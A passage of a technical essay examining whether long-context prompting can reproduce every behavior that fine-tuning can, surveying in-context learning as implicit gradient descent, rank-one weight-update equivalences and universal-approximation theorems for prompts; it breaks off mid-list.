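# Whether Long-Context Prompting Can Reach Every Behavior That Fine-Tuning Can

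## Prompts, weight updates and what it means for one to reach the other

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, which produces a long list of numbers called the model's weights. There are then two common ways to make the model do a particular job, such as sorting customer complaints or declining dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the job. Prompting leaves the weights as they are and places instructions or worked examples in the input, before the query the model has to answer. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from material in its input, and many-shot prompting when that material includes hundreds or thousands of examples.

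Earlier models had room for only a handful of examples, so prompting could hardly compete with training on thousands. Inputs can now hold an entire training set, so it is reasonable to ask whether a prompt can produce every behavior that a change of weights can. The answer has practical importance for developers because they cannot fine-tune some of the strongest models. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the flagship model released in September 2026, lists fine-tuning as "Not supported". The answer also matters for safety, because if prompts can do whatever fine-tuning can, a company that keeps fine-tuning to itself may be restricting what others can make its model do less than it thinks.

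### How a transformer turns a prompt into probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it uses.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token in the input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them in two steps.

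The first step, attention, is the only one in which one position in the text can affect another. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to produce a query vector *q* (unrelated to the user's query), a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. To update position *i*, the layer takes the dot product of *q* at position *i* with *k* at every position up to and including *i*, and scales the results. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, called attention weights. The layer uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the vector at position *i*.

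The feed-forward layer comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

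Frozen weights are matrices that stay the same whatever the input is. With the weights frozen, a prompt can influence the answer only through the keys and values computed at its own positions, which later positions use through attention. Those keys and values do not depend on anything after the prompt, so a server can compute them once and reuse them for every query that follows the same prompt.

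### What fine-tuning and LoRA change

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), a study from KAIST and Google DeepMind, represents a model as *y* = LM_θ(*x*), where *x* is the input, *y* the output and θ the weights. In-context learning puts example pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ) before a new query and leaves θ unchanged.

Fine-tuning instead uses the same pairs to change the model's weights. The trainer computes a loss, usually the sum of −log *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) over the examples, which is large when the model gives the right answers little probability. The trainer then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. This produces a new set of weights θ′. The examples no longer need to be in the input, and the new weights apply to every later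 input, including inputs unrelated to the task.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix *W* fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in *W*, and training adjusts only those. The rank also limits the kind of change LoRA can make, because at rank 8 the addition can shift the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, compared prompting with both methods. The distinction matters because a prompt that performs as well as LoRA may still perform worse than full fine-tuning.

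### Hard and soft prompts

A hard prompt is what a person types, a sequence of ordinary tokens from the vocabulary. Each token has one fixed vector in the model's table, so a hard prompt can only feed the model sequences of these vectors.

A soft prompt drops this restriction by using freely chosen vectors in place of token vectors. Researchers usually find these vectors by gradient descent on the same loss as in fine-tuning, but with the model's weights frozen. Every hard prompt is thus also a soft prompt, but most soft prompts correspond to no text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of ten-token hard prompts is finite, at 10⁵⁰, while ten free vectors can vary continuously in each of their thousands of coordinates.

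Soft prompts fall between the two methods, because finding one requires training and access to the model's internals but does not change the weights. People who use a model through a company's interface can usually send only text and perhaps images, so a theorem about soft prompts does not establish what these users can achieve by typing.

### How much training data fits in the context

The context window is the number of tokens that a model can process at once. Among the leading models of late 2026, it is about one million. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model's window as 1 million. For the models released in November, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, the four Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max,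 and 1.05 million for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The Gemini 1.5 Pro model in the 2024 study from KAIST and Google DeepMind already accepted 2 million.

One reason for the plateau is that ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the tokens quadruples the computation, as Dotson (2026) explains in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*. Subquadratic's model skips most of these comparisons and offers a window of 4 million tokens. Riley (2026), in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, reports that 0GM-2.0 can draw on 120 million tokens of memory. That figure is hard to compare with a context window because the model looks up stored material when it needs it, and the test results are the company's own.

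One million tokens can hold 10,000 training examples of 100 tokens each, with no room left for the query and the answer. GPT-6 Astra's input limit can hold 9,220 such examples. Many real training sets have fewer total tokens than that. Bertsch and colleagues used five classification datasets of 5,452 to 19,286 examples, with average example lengths of 21 to 27 tokens. The smallest dataset works out to about 124,000 tokens and the largest to about 400,000, so any of them would fit in a current window. Their sixth dataset, SAMSum, has 14,732 examples, each a conversation with a summary. At 168 tokens per example, it totals about 2.5 million tokens, which is too many for any of the million-token models.

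A model may not make good use of a full window. Subquadratic's chief executive told Dotson that the enterprises his company has worked with typically keep to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens even when the model accepts a million. He sells long windows, so he has a reason to emphasize unused capacity, but the 2024 study found something similar. Scores rose with more examples, levelled off, and began to fall as the prompt approached the limit. Newer models may hold up better.

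### Behavior and reach

Here, a model's behavior on a task is its distribution of answers to each of the task's queries. A prompt *P* reaches a fine-tuned behavior if the unchanged model, given *P*, answers every query nearly as the fine-tuned model does. Formally, if θ and θ′ are the original and fine-tuned weights, the distance between *p*_θ(· | *P*, *x*) and *p*_θ′(· | *x*) must be at most some small tolerance ε for every query *x* of the task. One convenient distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of answers, taken over all such sets.

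Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on restaurant reviews with the labels flipped, so that it answers "positive" to complaints and "negative" to praise. Given the review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", the fine-tuned model answers "positive". The prompt "Answer positive to whatever follows" easily gets the same answer from the original model. But with that prompt, the original model also answers "positive" to "Best pasta in the city", where the fine-tuned model answers "negative". Over 100 reviews, half of them complaints, the two models agree 50 times, which is no better than chance. Someone could write a new prompt for each review, but then that person would be doing the classifying.

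A single prompt for all reviews has to convey the rule itself. The instruction "Give the opposite of the correct label" might do this, or several hundred flipped examples might, though how closely real models follow flipped examples has to be tested by experiment. Even if the instruction works on clear cases, it may fail on a review like "Fine, I suppose". If the fine-tuned model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 and the prompted model gives it 0.95, both will usually return the same word, but the distance between them is 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.10, the prompt does not reach the behavior.

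Most experiments measure accuracy, which is a coarser test than this. Two classifiers that each get 90% of queries right can disagree on 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different queries. Experimenters also tend to constrain the outputs. Bertsch and colleagues restricted their prompted models to valid labels, because the models sometimes produced invalid ones when given few examples, and they gave the fine-tuned model an output layer that could produce only labels. These constraints are sensible for comparing accuracy, but they exclude part of the behavior from the comparison, namely whether the model keeps to the format.

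Because we require one prompt for all queries, experiments with retrieval are weaker evidence. In these experiments, software picks the most relevant examples anew for each query, so a good score shows only that each query has a suitable prompt, not that one prompt suits every query. Retrieval's advantage over a fixed set of examples seems to shrink as prompts get longer. On Banking-77, a set of banking questions, Bertsch and colleagues found that retrieval beat a random choice of examples by 51.5 percentage points with one example in the prompt and by 4.9 points with 1,500. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, picking the examples most similar to each query gave a statistically significant gain over one random set in only 5 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. A fixed prompt is also cheaper to run, since the server can store its keys and values. At OpenAI's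 listed prices, a full 922,000-token input to GPT-6 Astra costs about $18 when the server processes it afresh and under $2 when it comes from storage.

### Three claims about what prompts can do

"A prompt can do anything fine-tuning can" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

- The construction claim: there is some transformer, with weights that a designer may choose for the purpose, such that every behavior in a broad class has a prompt that reaches it.
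- The pretrained-model claim: for a given model that already exists, every behavior that fine-tuning could give it has a prompt that reaches it.
- The data claim: for a given model, the fine-tuning examples themselves, placed in the context, are such a prompt.

The construction claim resembles the fact that one computer can run any program. The designer builds a model that treats its prompt as a program, so the prompt determines what the model computes. We can infer little from this about a model such as Llama-2-7B, whose weights come from training on ordinary text rather than from a design for running programs. Finding the prompt is a separate problem, since under either of the first two claims a prompt may exist that nobody knows how to find.

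The data claim is the most demanding because it specifies the prompt. It can fail while the pretrained-model claim holds. For example, 5,000 flipped reviews might not change the model's behavior even though one well-chosen paragraph does. The data claim also cannot be tested when the data exceed the context window, as SAMSum's 2.5 million tokens do for most current models. Moreover, the same data can produce different fine-tuned models, depending on the learning rate, the number of passes and the random order of the examples. Bertsch and colleagues ran their fine-tuning with several random seeds for this or a similar reason. A fair test of the data claim should not require a prompted model to match one fine-tuned model more closely than two models fine-tuned on the same data match each other.

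If the data claim held for every dataset, the pretrained-model claim would follow, and so would a version of the construction claim. None of these implications holds in reverse.

### Three views of the relation

Some researchers hold that context has the same effect as a weight update. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues describe in-context learning as a form of gradient descent that happens as the model processes its input, and Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google Research treat the effect of a context as equivalent to a temporary change in the weights. If they are right, even the data claim starts to look plausible.

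Others think that prompts only select among what pretraining taught. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Stanford model in-context learning as inferring which already learned task the prompt belongs to. Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi at Oxford argue that a prompt can bring out or combine existing skills but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns. On this view, the pretrained-model claim is false because some behaviors require changing the weights.

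The remaining view is that prompting and fine-tuning learn differently, so each may pick up something from the same examples that the other misses. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind come close to this view in their work on generalization, as do Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi at Johns Hopkins, who dispute that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Someone with this view can accept that a prompt reaches many fine-tuned behaviors, but would still expect the data claim to fail often, in both directions.

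## In-context learning as an implicit weight update

The best argument that putting examples in context has the same effect as training on them starts with a simple prediction problem. One step of training changes the model's answer to a new query by a sum over the training examples, and an attention layer with those examples in its context can compute the same sum. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof.

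### One training step as a sum over examples

The problem is linear regression. A learner receives *N* examples, each an input *x*ᵢ with its answer *y*ᵢ, and predicts *Wx* for a new input *x*. Here *W* is a matrix of weights, or a single weight if inputs and answers are single numbers. The loss is half the average squared error:

*L*(*W*) = (1/2*N*) Σ ‖*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖²

If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, one step of gradient descent changes *W* by

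Δ*W* = −(η/*N*) Σ (*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢᵀ

When *W* starts at 0, the term in brackets is just −*y*ᵢ. The prediction for a new input *x* after the step is then

Δ*W x* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*)

Each example contributes its answer, weighted by the dot product of its input with the new input. An attention layer weights its value vectors in much the same way. If the key for example *i* is *x*ᵢ, the value is *y*ᵢ and the query is *x*, then linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, computes Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*). The matrix that multiplies the layer's output can supply the remaining factor η/*N*.

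In this example, the training pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0 and the learning rate is 0.4. For the training route, Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 and η/*N* is 0.2, so the weight moves from 0 to 2 and the prediction for input 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. For the attention route, the query 3 has dot products of 3 and 6 with the keys 1 and 2. Weighting the values 2 and 4 by these gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 6 again.

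The rate of 0.4 happens to take the weight straight to the correct value. With a rate of 0.1, the prediction would be wrong, but both routes would still give the same value, 1.5.

Several layers can carry out several steps of gradient descent. In the construction, each layer also subtracts the new weight's prediction from each example's answer, so the next layer receives only the remaining errors. At a rate of 0.2, the first layer predicts 3 for our query and replaces the answers 2 and 4 with errors of 1 and 2. A second identical layer adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Two ordinary steps of gradient descent move the weight to 1 and then to 1.5, which also gives 4.5.

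### What transformers learn when trained on regression

So far we know only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with a new hidden rule and most often ten examples. Although the training objective did not include imitating gradient descent, the trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step, even on inputs from a wider range than in training. Its weights also matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged.

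Unlike a language model, this setup has no softmax, and it places each input and its answer at the same position, whereas text puts them one after the other. To address the second difference, the team trained a two-layer model on inputs and answers at separate positions. The model came to match one gradient step, apparently because its first layer had learned to copy each answer to the position of its input. When the team restored softmax and the usual normalization, the match with gradient descent remained but was worse. They also showed that a feed-forward layer placed before attention lets the same mechanism fit curves such as sine waves. Their experiments used small transformers and simple problems, and they expected these results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

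Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues found in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) that transformers can learn to imitate algorithms other than gradient descent. They trained transformers of different depths on regression problems with eight-number inputs. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which solves directly for the best-fitting weights. When the answers were noisy, the models behaved like ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise, which also fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning. A small auxiliary network could recover the least-squares weights from the activations in a trained model's later layers.

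These findings help the case for prompting. Akyürek and colleagues' deeper models seem to arrive at the least-squares solution, which is where a long run of gradient descent on the same examples would end up. Having only a few dozen layers in a forward pass therefore does not necessarily prevent a prompt from matching thousands of training steps. A model with frozen weights can evidently fit a second, smaller model to its prompt and hold it in its activations.

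The algebra also works in the other direction, a point that Dai, Sun and colleagues made in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022). Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a sum of products, each pairing an error signal *e*ᵢ with an input *x*ᵢ. Applied to a new input, the trained layer therefore computes

*W*₀*x* + Σ *e*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*)

and the second term is linear attention with errors as values and past inputs as keys. Read backwards, any linear attention over a context has the same effect as adding the matrix Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ to a layer's weights. Dai and colleagues took this as a reason to regard in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, and they reported similarities between prompted and fine-tuned GPT models. The identity alone is weaker than that. It holds for any values whatever, including ones that are not the errors of any sensible loss.

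The matrix Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ has the attractive property of being the same for every query. Softmax removes this property because it makes each example's attention weight depend on how the query matches everything else in the context.

### An exact result for ordinary attention

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that needs neither linear attention nor regression. It concerns the step from an attention layer to the feed-forward layer after it. Write *h*(*x*) for the vector that the feed-forward layer receives at the query's position when there is no prompt, and *h*(*P*, *x*) for the vector it receives when the prompt *P* comes first. Let *W* be the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. We want a change *M* that has the same effect as the prompt:

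(*W* + *M*) *h*(*x*) = *W h*(*P*, *x*)

Subtracting *W h*(*x*) from both sides leaves *M h*(*x*) = *W*(*h*(*P*, *x*) − *h*(*x*)). If *h*(*x*) is not zero, this is a solution:

Δ*W* = *W*(*h*(*P*, *x*) − *h*(*x*)) *h*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*h*(*x*)‖²

Multiplying Δ*W* by *h*(*x*) on the right confirms the solution, because *h*(*x*)ᵀ*h*(*x*) equals ‖*h*(*x*)‖², which cancels the denominator. Since Δ*W* is a column vector times a row vector, it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Dherin and colleagues also proved that no other solution has a smaller sum of squared entries. Adding Δ*W* does not change *W*'s effect on any vector perpendicular to *h*(*x*).

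In a real transformer, the block also adds the attention output directly to its own output, so part of the prompt's effect bypasses *W*. A second change accounts for this part by adding *h*(*P*, *x*) − *h*(*x*) to the block's final bias, a vector that the block adds to its output for every input. The next block then receives the same input as it would have with the prompt, and the same argument applies to each later block. In a ten-layer transformer that the team trained on regression, the two computations agreed to within about 10⁻⁶.

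Many current language models have no biases and use feed-forward layers with an additional matrix that acts as a gate. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to these designs. For Google's Gemma models, the prompt's effect can be expressed as a rank-one change to each of the two matrices that read the feed-forward layer's input, plus a change to a list of scale factors that multiplies its output. For Meta's Llama models, the two input matrices also receive rank-one changes, but a rank-one change to the layer's output matrix replaces the change to the scale factors.

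They ran the test on Gemma 3 and Falcon models and covered Llama by proof only. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The smallest Gemma model first wrote the forecast with the prompt in place. The researchers then removed the prompt and computed new weights before each token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the two versions chose the same token every time. With the less precise 16-bit arithmetic common in practice, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable form of the calculation raised agreement to 100%.

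### Why one prompt needs many updates

The researchers had to compute new weights for each token because the formula for Δ*W* contains *h*(*x*), which changes with the query. For a two-dimensional example, suppose *W* is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and a prompt adds (1, 1) to the attention output for every query.

For query A, with *h* = (1, 0), the feed-forward layer should act as though it had received (2, 1). The formula gives a Δ*W* with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), which achieves this. For query B, with *h* = (0, 1), the target is (1, 2), and the formula gives rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). If we apply A's update to query B, it contributes nothing, and the model answers as if it had never seen the prompt.

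Adding the two updates gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which is correct for both A and B. On query C, where *h* = (1, 1), the combined update fails, producing (3, 3) instead of the target (2, 2). No other matrix can do better, because A and B together determine all four entries.

A bias of (1, 1) would solve this particular problem, since the prompt shifts every query by the same amount. With real prompts and softmax attention, the shift depends on the query, so a fixed bias and a fixed matrix together will generally still leave some error. Dherin and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that context cannot be converted exactly into fixed attention weights in standard linear-attention transformers either.

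If we can choose the weights after seeing the query, we can easily get an exact match, and we could make the model give almost any other answer too. Goldwaser and colleagues rely on this flexibility in their proof. They show that, for a given nonzero input, we can add any vector to the layer's output by changing the output parameters. They remark that changes to the last layer alone could in theory account for the entire prompt. Choosing new weights for each query gives us the same freedom as writing a new prompt for each restaurant review, so the exact match is less impressive than it first appears.

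The theorem also does not depend on the model having learned anything. It holds for random weights, for prompts without examples, and when a recurrent network replaces attention. Dherin and colleagues show that the updates from successive prompt tokens have the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive weight changes can be written that way. If a matrix changes by *G*, there is always a linear loss whose gradient produces *G*. The comparison with training would be informative if the loss measured performance on the task.

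They offer some evidence of this kind. They took a transformer pretrained on regression, fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the examples in a prompt, and compared the result with the implicit updates from the same examples. Error on new queries fell similarly under both, and the two updates pointed in closely related directions. This supports the view better than the theorem does, though it comes from the same simple problem as the earlier work.

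### Turning a prompt into one fixed update

If each query has its own ideal update, a natural next step is to look for one update that suits them all tolerably well. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, do this by least squares. They run the model on a few sample inputs with the instruction in place and record the attention outputs in every layer. They then run it on the same inputs without the instruction. In each layer, the average difference between the two runs becomes a fixed vector, which plays the part of a bias. They also fit a fixed matrix that comes as close as possible to the separate updates:

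Δ*W* = (Σ *W*δᵢ*h*ᵢᵀ)(Σ *h*ᵢ*h*ᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where *h*ᵢ is the attention output for sample *i* without the instruction and δᵢ is the shift that the instruction causes. They work upwards through the layers, measuring each difference with the lower layers already changed.

For the three queries A, B and C, the matrix part of this method gives a Δ*W* with every entry equal to 2/3. It shifts A and B by (2/3, 2/3) and C by (4/3, 4/3), but each should move by (1, 1), so every coordinate is off by 1/3. The separate vector would remove this error, but only because we chose the same shift for every query.

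Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Original model with the prompt | Changed weights, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three single-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
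| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up values in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

The arithmetic result slightly overstates the method's accuracy because it is the best of ten rounds of updating, with 20 new problems each round. The updated model also did well at rewriting toxic comments, reducing the share of toxic output from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% with the prompt, but its rewrites were less close in meaning to the reference versions.

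The dictionary test exposes a more serious weakness. The 91% accuracy applies to questions phrased like those used to compute the update. When the researchers reworded the questions, accuracy fell to 42.7%, and even with only four entries it fell from 100% to 83.3%. They attribute this to the update overfitting to particular phrasings. In terms of reach, the update fails on part of the query set, and a test with familiar wording would have missed most of these failures.

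A suitable fixed update may still exist despite the low scores here. The method fits internal vectors from a few examples (five for the capitals), and ordinary fine-tuning on a large sample of the prompted model's answers might work much better. But the scores do show that having an exact update for each query does not guarantee a single update that works well for all queries.

### Objections from pretrained language models

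Most of the evidence that in-context learning resembles gradient descent comes from transformers that researchers built by hand or trained only on regression. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi asked whether the resemblance holds for models trained on ordinary text. They point out that the regression models are trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas a language model acquires the ability as a by-product of predicting text. They also object that the hand-built weights are unlike those of real models. In the construction we worked through, for example, the key and query matrices copy the input and discard the answer, so nearly all their entries are zero.

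Another objection from Shen and colleagues is their finding that in-context learning and gradient descent differ in how sensitive they are to the order of the examples. One gradient step on a whole set of examples sums over them, so their order has no effect, but a pretrained model's answers often change when someone rearranges the examples in its prompt. Order dependence alone proves little, because training on one example at a time is also sensitive to order.

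They then compared prompting with gradient descent directly in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion weights. Agreement between the two varied with the dataset and the number of examples, and prompting changed the model's output distribution differently than gradient descent did. This difference is their most relevant finding for reach, which requires the distributions to be close.

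*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the similarity scores used as evidence of a connection between in-context learning and gradient descent in language models. It also scored models with untrained weights, a control that earlier work lacked. These models cannot learn from a prompt, yet their scores were comparable to those of trained models. High scores are therefore poor evidence that in-context learning works by gradient descent, which weakens the empirical side of Dai and colleagues' case.

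Deutch and colleagues also found that in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning differ in how information moves between layers. During a forward pass, what a model does with the examples at layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 4, a restriction they call layer causality. In ordinary fine-tuning, the trainer computes the error at the top of the model and passes it back down, so the change to layer 5 depends on every layer above it. They designed a form of gradient descent with the same restriction as the forward pass, and it resembled in-context learning considerably more than ordinary gradient descent did.

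That improvement offers some support for the view of context as training, because it suggests that a modified version of the idea fits pretrained models better. It offers less support for the data claim, because developers fine-tune with ordinary gradient descent, and a prompt that mimics some other learning procedure may not produce the same model.

The rank-one theorem makes no assumption about how the weights arose, so it applies to LLaMA-7B as much as to a regression model, and the objections about artificial weights do not apply to it. But it makes a weaker claim, that some weight change would have the same effect as the prompt on a given query. It leaves open whether that change resembles the result of training on the prompt's examples. Goldwaser and colleagues state explicitly that the equivalence does not show that a transformer actually runs such a learning algorithm. I therefore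 consider the objections largely unanswered for pretrained language models.

These objections are about the mechanism, but reach is about behavior, and a prompt could lead a model to the same answers as fine-tuning through an entirely different mechanism. If Shen and colleagues are right, one argument for the data claim fails, but the claim might still be true for many datasets.

### From the equivalence to reach

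For every prompt *P* and query *x*, the equivalence gives a weight change Δ(*P*, *x*) that makes the model answer *x* without the prompt as it would with the prompt. This does not imply that prompts can do whatever weight changes can.

The weight change equivalent to a prompt may vary with the query, while a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for all queries. More importantly, the equivalence shows only that a given prompt has a matching weight change. The claim about pretrained models requires the converse, that a given weight change has a matching prompt, and this does not follow from the equivalence.

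The second problem would remain even if each prompt corresponded to one fixed update. In a toy model, the inputs are pairs of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂), and the prediction is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ plus the output of a linear attention layer. Both weights start at 0, and the attention layer's key and query matrices happen to keep *x*₁ and discard *x*₂. Any set of examples in the context then adds *cx*₁ to the prediction, where *c* is the same for every query. Changing *w*₁ from 0 to *c* would have exactly the same effect.

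Fine-tuning can make the model predict *x*₂ by changing *w*₂ to 1. The fine-tuned model answers 0 for the input (3, 0) and 7 for (3, 7). With any prompt, the original model gives both inputs the same answer, 3*c*, so it must be wrong by at least 3.5 on one of them. No prompt can therefore reproduce this weight change, even though every prompt is equivalent to some weight change.

The toy model could have given the opposite result with different weights. In the one-dimensional regression example, a context can produce any weight. The single example (1, −12.5) moves the weight from 0 to −5 at a learning rate of 0.4. The two cases differ in which weight changes the model's attention layers can imitate, and the equivalence does not determine that for any particular model.

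The resemblance to training is a better argument for the data claim than the exact theorem is. The data claim would follow if the implicit update from any set of examples were close, for all queries at once, to the result of fine-tuning on those examples. Von Oswald and colleagues showed something close to this for linear regression, in models trained on that task. For language models, the comparisons by Shen and colleagues and by Deutch and colleagues are evidence against such a general resemblance.

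## Proofs that a suitable prompt exists

Several theorems start from a behavior and prove that some prompt produces it. Most of them show that a single frozen transformer can compute any function in some large class when given a suitable prompt. The same prompt works for all of the function's inputs, and the result is either exact or within a chosen error. A fine-tuned model's behavior is also a function, from queries to distributions of answers, so if the class includes that function, some prompt reaches the behavior.

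A theorem that a suitable prompt exists supports only the construction claim if the person writing the proof may pick the transformer's weights. What the theorem shows also depends on whether the prompt is hard or soft, and whether it is short enough to use.

### Prompts that encode a program or a network

The broadest class is all computable functions, those that some computer program can calculate. Qiu and colleagues proved in 2025 that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that a single transformer can compute any of these functions given the right prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues point out in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) that the proof needs a suitably constructed transformer.

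The prompt serves as the program. Turing completeness concerns finite strings of symbols, so this result is about hard prompts. No fixed prompt length is enough, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of each length and there are infinitely many computable functions. The model also needs room to write out intermediate steps. Without them, a transformer of constant depth and finite precision can compute only relatively simple functions, according to work reviewed in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025).

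Most other results concern soft prompts and continuous functions. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that soft prompts can approximate any Lipschitz function from sequences to sequences, meaning one whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) uses a prefix, a form of soft prompt that supplies vectors directly to the attention layers. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, explain that with a prefix, one attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and that for functions of whole sequences the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

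The word "pretrained" in that title means only that the weights stay frozen while the prompt varies. The proof relies on particular weights, and Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, object that training is not guaranteed to find or even approximate them. The prompts are also long. For error ε and inputs made of *p* numbers, Nakada and colleagues give the length as ε raised to a negative power that grows with *p*². If the exponent were exactly −*p*², an error of 0.1 would require 10,000 vectors for two-number inputs and a billion for three-number inputs.

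Nakada and colleagues shorten the prompt needed for smooth functions by letting it describe a neural network, which their transformer then runs. A weight matrix of rank *r* is a sum of *r* products, each a column vector times a row vector. The prompt lists these vectors, labeled by layer. Suppose the first matrix is the column (3, 0) times the row (1, 2), and the input is (4, 1). The transformer takes the dot product of the row and the input, which is 6, and multiplies the column by it to get (18, 0), the same result as multiplying the input by the matrix. It writes this result as a new vector after the input and goes on to the network's next layer. One seven-layer transformer can run every network of a given width without error, and the prompt needs twice as many vectors as the sum of the matrices' ranks.

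For β-times differentiable functions, this gives a prompt length of about ε^(−*p*/2β), ignoring constants and logarithms. But the constants are large. With β = 1 and inputs of three numbers, the stated error bound begins to apply at 322,452 prompt vectors, which a current context window could hold. With inputs of ten numbers, it begins to apply at about 2.8 billion, and the network the prompt describes must be about ten million numbers wide.

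A variant of the theorem has a fixed prompt length. If the transformer's first layer uses a specially designed, partly periodic function in place of the usual nonlinear one, a prompt of 181,440 vectors is enough to approximate any continuous function of ten numbers to any accuracy. Greater accuracy requires more decimal places in the vectors, because a limited number of digits would allow only finitely many prompts of that length. A hard prompt can't gain accuracy this way, since each of its vectors comes from a fixed table.

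### How to prompt an untrained attention layer

Hsu and Lai draw a transformer's weights at random, instead of designing or training them, and still find a soft prompt for every function in a broad class. Their very small model takes a query *x* made of *d* numbers, appends a 1 and some zeros, passes the result through one softmax attention layer, and outputs the last number.

The prompt makes this layer imitate a kernel estimator, a statistical method from the 1960s. Given sample points *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with known answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, the estimator predicts the answer at *x* by averaging the known answers, with more weight on nearby points. The weight of point *i* is

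exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*²)

where the bandwidth *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. When we expand the square, the term in ‖*x*‖² is the same for every point, so it cancels from the average. The remaining weight is

exp(*x* · *x*ᵢ / *h*² − ‖*x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*²)

Softmax attention also computes an average with exponential weights, so the task is to make the two sets of weights agree. Let *W* be the query and key matrices multiplied together and scaled, and let *w* be the column of the value matrix that feeds the output. A prompt vector *p*ᵢ then has an attention weight proportional to exp((*x*, 1, 0, …) · *Wp*ᵢ) and contributes the value *w* · *p*ᵢ. The layer matches the estimator if each prompt vector satisfies these equations:

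- the first *d* rows of *W*, applied to *p*ᵢ, give *x*ᵢ / *h*²
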